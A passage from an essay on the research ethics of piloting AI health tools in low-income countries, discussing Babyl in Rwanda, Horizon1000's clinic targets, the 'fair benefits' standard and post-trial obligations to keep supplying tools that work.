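The electronic records and laboratories at Penda's clinics made the research easier and also safer, because a clinician could check doubtful advice with a test. Trying an unproven tool first in a rural clinic with one overworked nurse would be hard to justify. But if researchers never move beyond well-equipped clinics, the poorer ones get neither the tool nor evidence about whether it would be worth having.

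Babyl also tended to reach people who already had advantages. In *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda*, 95% of active users owned smartphones, and most lived in towns. The researchers deliberately chose different kinds of user, so these figures don't describe all of Babyl's patients. Older people's difficulties are stronger evidence of this tendency. Everyone over 50 in the study needed help to register, and five of the 12 health centres had no Babyl agent to give it.

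Horizon1000's target of reaching 1,000 clinics by 2028 could push it towards those with electricity and a good connection, because they are the quickest to add. Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund, a large funder of work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, warned at the launch that many African clinics lack internet access and some lack power. Rwanda, where internet access reaches about 97% of people, is one of the easier places to start. The partners could reserve a share of the 1,000 places for clinics without reliable power and publish how many they reach, even if each of these clinics costs several times as much.

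### When knowledge is benefit enough

Some ethicists think research can be fair to a poor country even if nobody there gets the product. Participants in a 2001 conference on research in developing countries, including Emanuel, argued that promising access to a tested product is too narrow a standard. A country might gain more from training, jobs, better clinics or useful knowledge. On their "fair benefits" view, the host community should judge whether the whole package is worth the burden, and sponsors should publish their agreements so that other communities can compare them.

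One of their examples was a trial of a hepatitis A vaccine among about 40,000 schoolchildren in Thailand. Critics objected that Thailand had no assurance of getting the vaccine at an affordable price after the trial. Defenders answered that the children received vaccines against both hepatitis A and hepatitis B, that the region's health services improved, and that Thai officials wanted the research.

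AI pilots can meet this standard. The researchers who studied Babyl report that their findings are informing Rwanda's redesign of its digital health strategy, so people who lost the service may at least get a better replacement. The Nairobi trial gave Kenya's health ministry good reason not to expect a large, quick improvement from this kind of software, and that knowledge could save far more than the trial cost. Requiring a rollout after every pilot would be a mistake, because it would commit countries to tools that don't work and discourage studies that might reveal this.

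The philosophers Alex John London and Kevin Zollman have pointed out that when communities negotiate separately under the fair benefits approach, a sponsor can take its study to whichever one asks for least. Poor countries competing for AI programmes are in this position, and a minister who demands price limits and source code may worry that the programme will go to a neighbouring country. It would help if several governments agreed on common terms, and Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa, which are all on Horizon1000's list, could do this together.

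The knowledge gained from a study is also a weaker excuse for withdrawing a tool that works. If a sponsor has shown that software prevents deaths, and can supply the model for a few cents per patient, the sponsor should not withdraw it because the study has answered its question. The duty to keep supplying it could reasonably end once the health system has had time to take over the cost or find another supplier.

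Both sides would know what to expect if they agreed, before the first patient took part, on what would happen when the study ended. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare in Cambodia* recommends that pilots set explicit criteria for continuing, expanding, changing or stopping. For Horizon1000, Rwanda and its partners could agree now on which results would justify paying for the tools after 2028, how much the government would then have to pay, and who would help clinics return to working without the tools if the results were poor.
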